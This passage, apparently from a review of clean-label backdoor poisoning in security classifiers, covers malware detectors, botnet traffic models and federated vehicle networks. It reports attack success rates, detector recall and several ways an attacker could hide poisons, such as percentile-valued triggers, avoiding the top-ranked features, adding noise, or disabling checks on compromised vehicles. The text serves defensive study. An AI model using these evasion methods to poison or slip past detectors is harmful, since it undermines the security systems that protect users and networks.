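|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| CombinedSHAP | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |

The last two methods favour values that occur together in real programs. They also use SHAP scores, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

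Isolation Forest was set to flag 2% of the examples, so flagging at random would catch about 2% of the poisons. It caught a smaller share than that against the last two methods on EMBER 2018. An attacker who used the 95th percentile instead of rare values could hide most of the poisons, but the attack's success rate would be 4 to 6 percentage points lower.

Utomo and colleagues conclude that the percentile method and CorrCountAbsSHAP offer the clearest trade-off among the methods they introduced. The older CombinedSHAP is also a strong choice for an attacker. On EMBER 2018, it succeeded more often than CorrCountAbsSHAP, and Isolation Forest detected fewer of its poisons.

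Spectral signatures gave a similar pattern on the same input features. Recall was 59% to 98% for rare values and for CountAbsSHAP, an older method that considers how common a value is and how small its SHAP score is. Recall was 1% to 10% for the percentile method and CorrCountAbsSHAP. A large shared shift may explain the high recall for rare values.

The attack's success also depended on which programs the attacker poisoned. With rare values on EMBER 2024, the attack succeeded 16% of the time when the attacker chose benign programs at random, compared with 99% when the attacker chose ones that resembled malware. Isolation Forest caught every poison in both cases.

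### Network traffic: clusters in four features

Severi, Boboila and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, exploit the fact that attackers tend to put triggers in the features that most influence a classifier. They tested their defence on traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, with each example summarising 30 seconds of connections. The defence works as follows:

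1. Use a decision tree to rank about 1,100 features, and keep the top four.
2. Group the benign-labelled examples into dense clusters on those four features.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious examples, then measure its loss on each remaining cluster.
4. Accept the clusters with the lowest loss, retrain, and repeat until the model has accepted 80% of the clusters.
5. Delete the rest, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from accepted examples.

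The detector uses density in the input features and loss under a model trained on more trusted data. It doesn't need a hidden layer or a set of verified examples.

Without a defence, the attack on a decision-tree model succeeded 51% to 88% of the time, depending on the poison rate. Deleting the suspect clusters reduced the success rate to between 0% and 6.5%, and patching reduced it to between 0% and 11%. The researchers describe the reduction as up to 90%. The largest measured drop was 88 percentage points, from 88.45% to 0.15%.

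The defence worked less well in two other tests. When the victim used a neural network, 11% to 32% of the poisons remained in the accepted data. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in detecting malicious traffic, was 46% to 65%, compared with 86% to 97% for the decision trees. When the attack used a stealthier trigger that imitated normal traffic, 31% to 65% of the poisons remained, although Severi and colleagues point out that this attack is also weaker.

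Severi and colleagues also ran the older image detectors on the neural network's activations. With 7,152 poisons, or 5% of the data, spectral signatures caught an average of 54 among the 1,000 examples it removed, while removing 1,000 at random would have caught about 50. Activation clustering never found the poisons. They attribute these results to the small, fully connected network, whose representations may differ from those of image networks. The trigger's values may also matter, given how much they changed recall in the malware tests.

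An attacker who knew about the defence could avoid the top four features. Severi and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack but did not test it.

### Vehicles that train a model together

In federated learning, several data owners train a shared model by exchanging weights while keeping their data private. Nobody can inspect the whole training set, so each owner has to look for poisons in its own data. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that learn to recognise false safety messages about position and speed.

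The attacker overwrites important features in 10% of a vehicle's benign messages with extreme values taken from malicious ones. The label stays "benign", but the attack is only loosely "clean-label" because the dataset defines benign messages as physically consistent, and a message with overwritten speeds or positions may not be.

The defence gives each benign-labelled message five scores:

- how much closer it is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one;
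- how many of its features have extreme values typical of malicious messages;
- the share of its 11 nearest neighbours labelled malicious;
- its loss under the current model;
- how many near-copies it has.

Each vehicle adds up the weighted scores, relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious, and removes some of the others. Sagduyu and colleagues report that this kept attack success low without reducing accuracy on clean messages. They don't test the scores separately, so it is unclear which ones produced this result.

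The neighbour score probably contributed little, because all the poisons have the same values in the overwritten features. If a vehicle holds at least 12 of them and searches on those features, each poison's 11 nearest neighbours will be other poisons labelled "benign", and its score will be zero. The count of near-copies suits this attack well, but an attacker could evade it by adding a little noise to each message.

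The paper models attack and defence as a game, but the attacker can only choose whether to attack, not how to change the poisons in response to the defence. The defence also runs on the compromised vehicles themselves, which is reasonable if the attacker can only tamper with a vehicle's data. An attacker who controls the vehicle's software could switch the check off, and the other vehicles would receive only the resulting weights.
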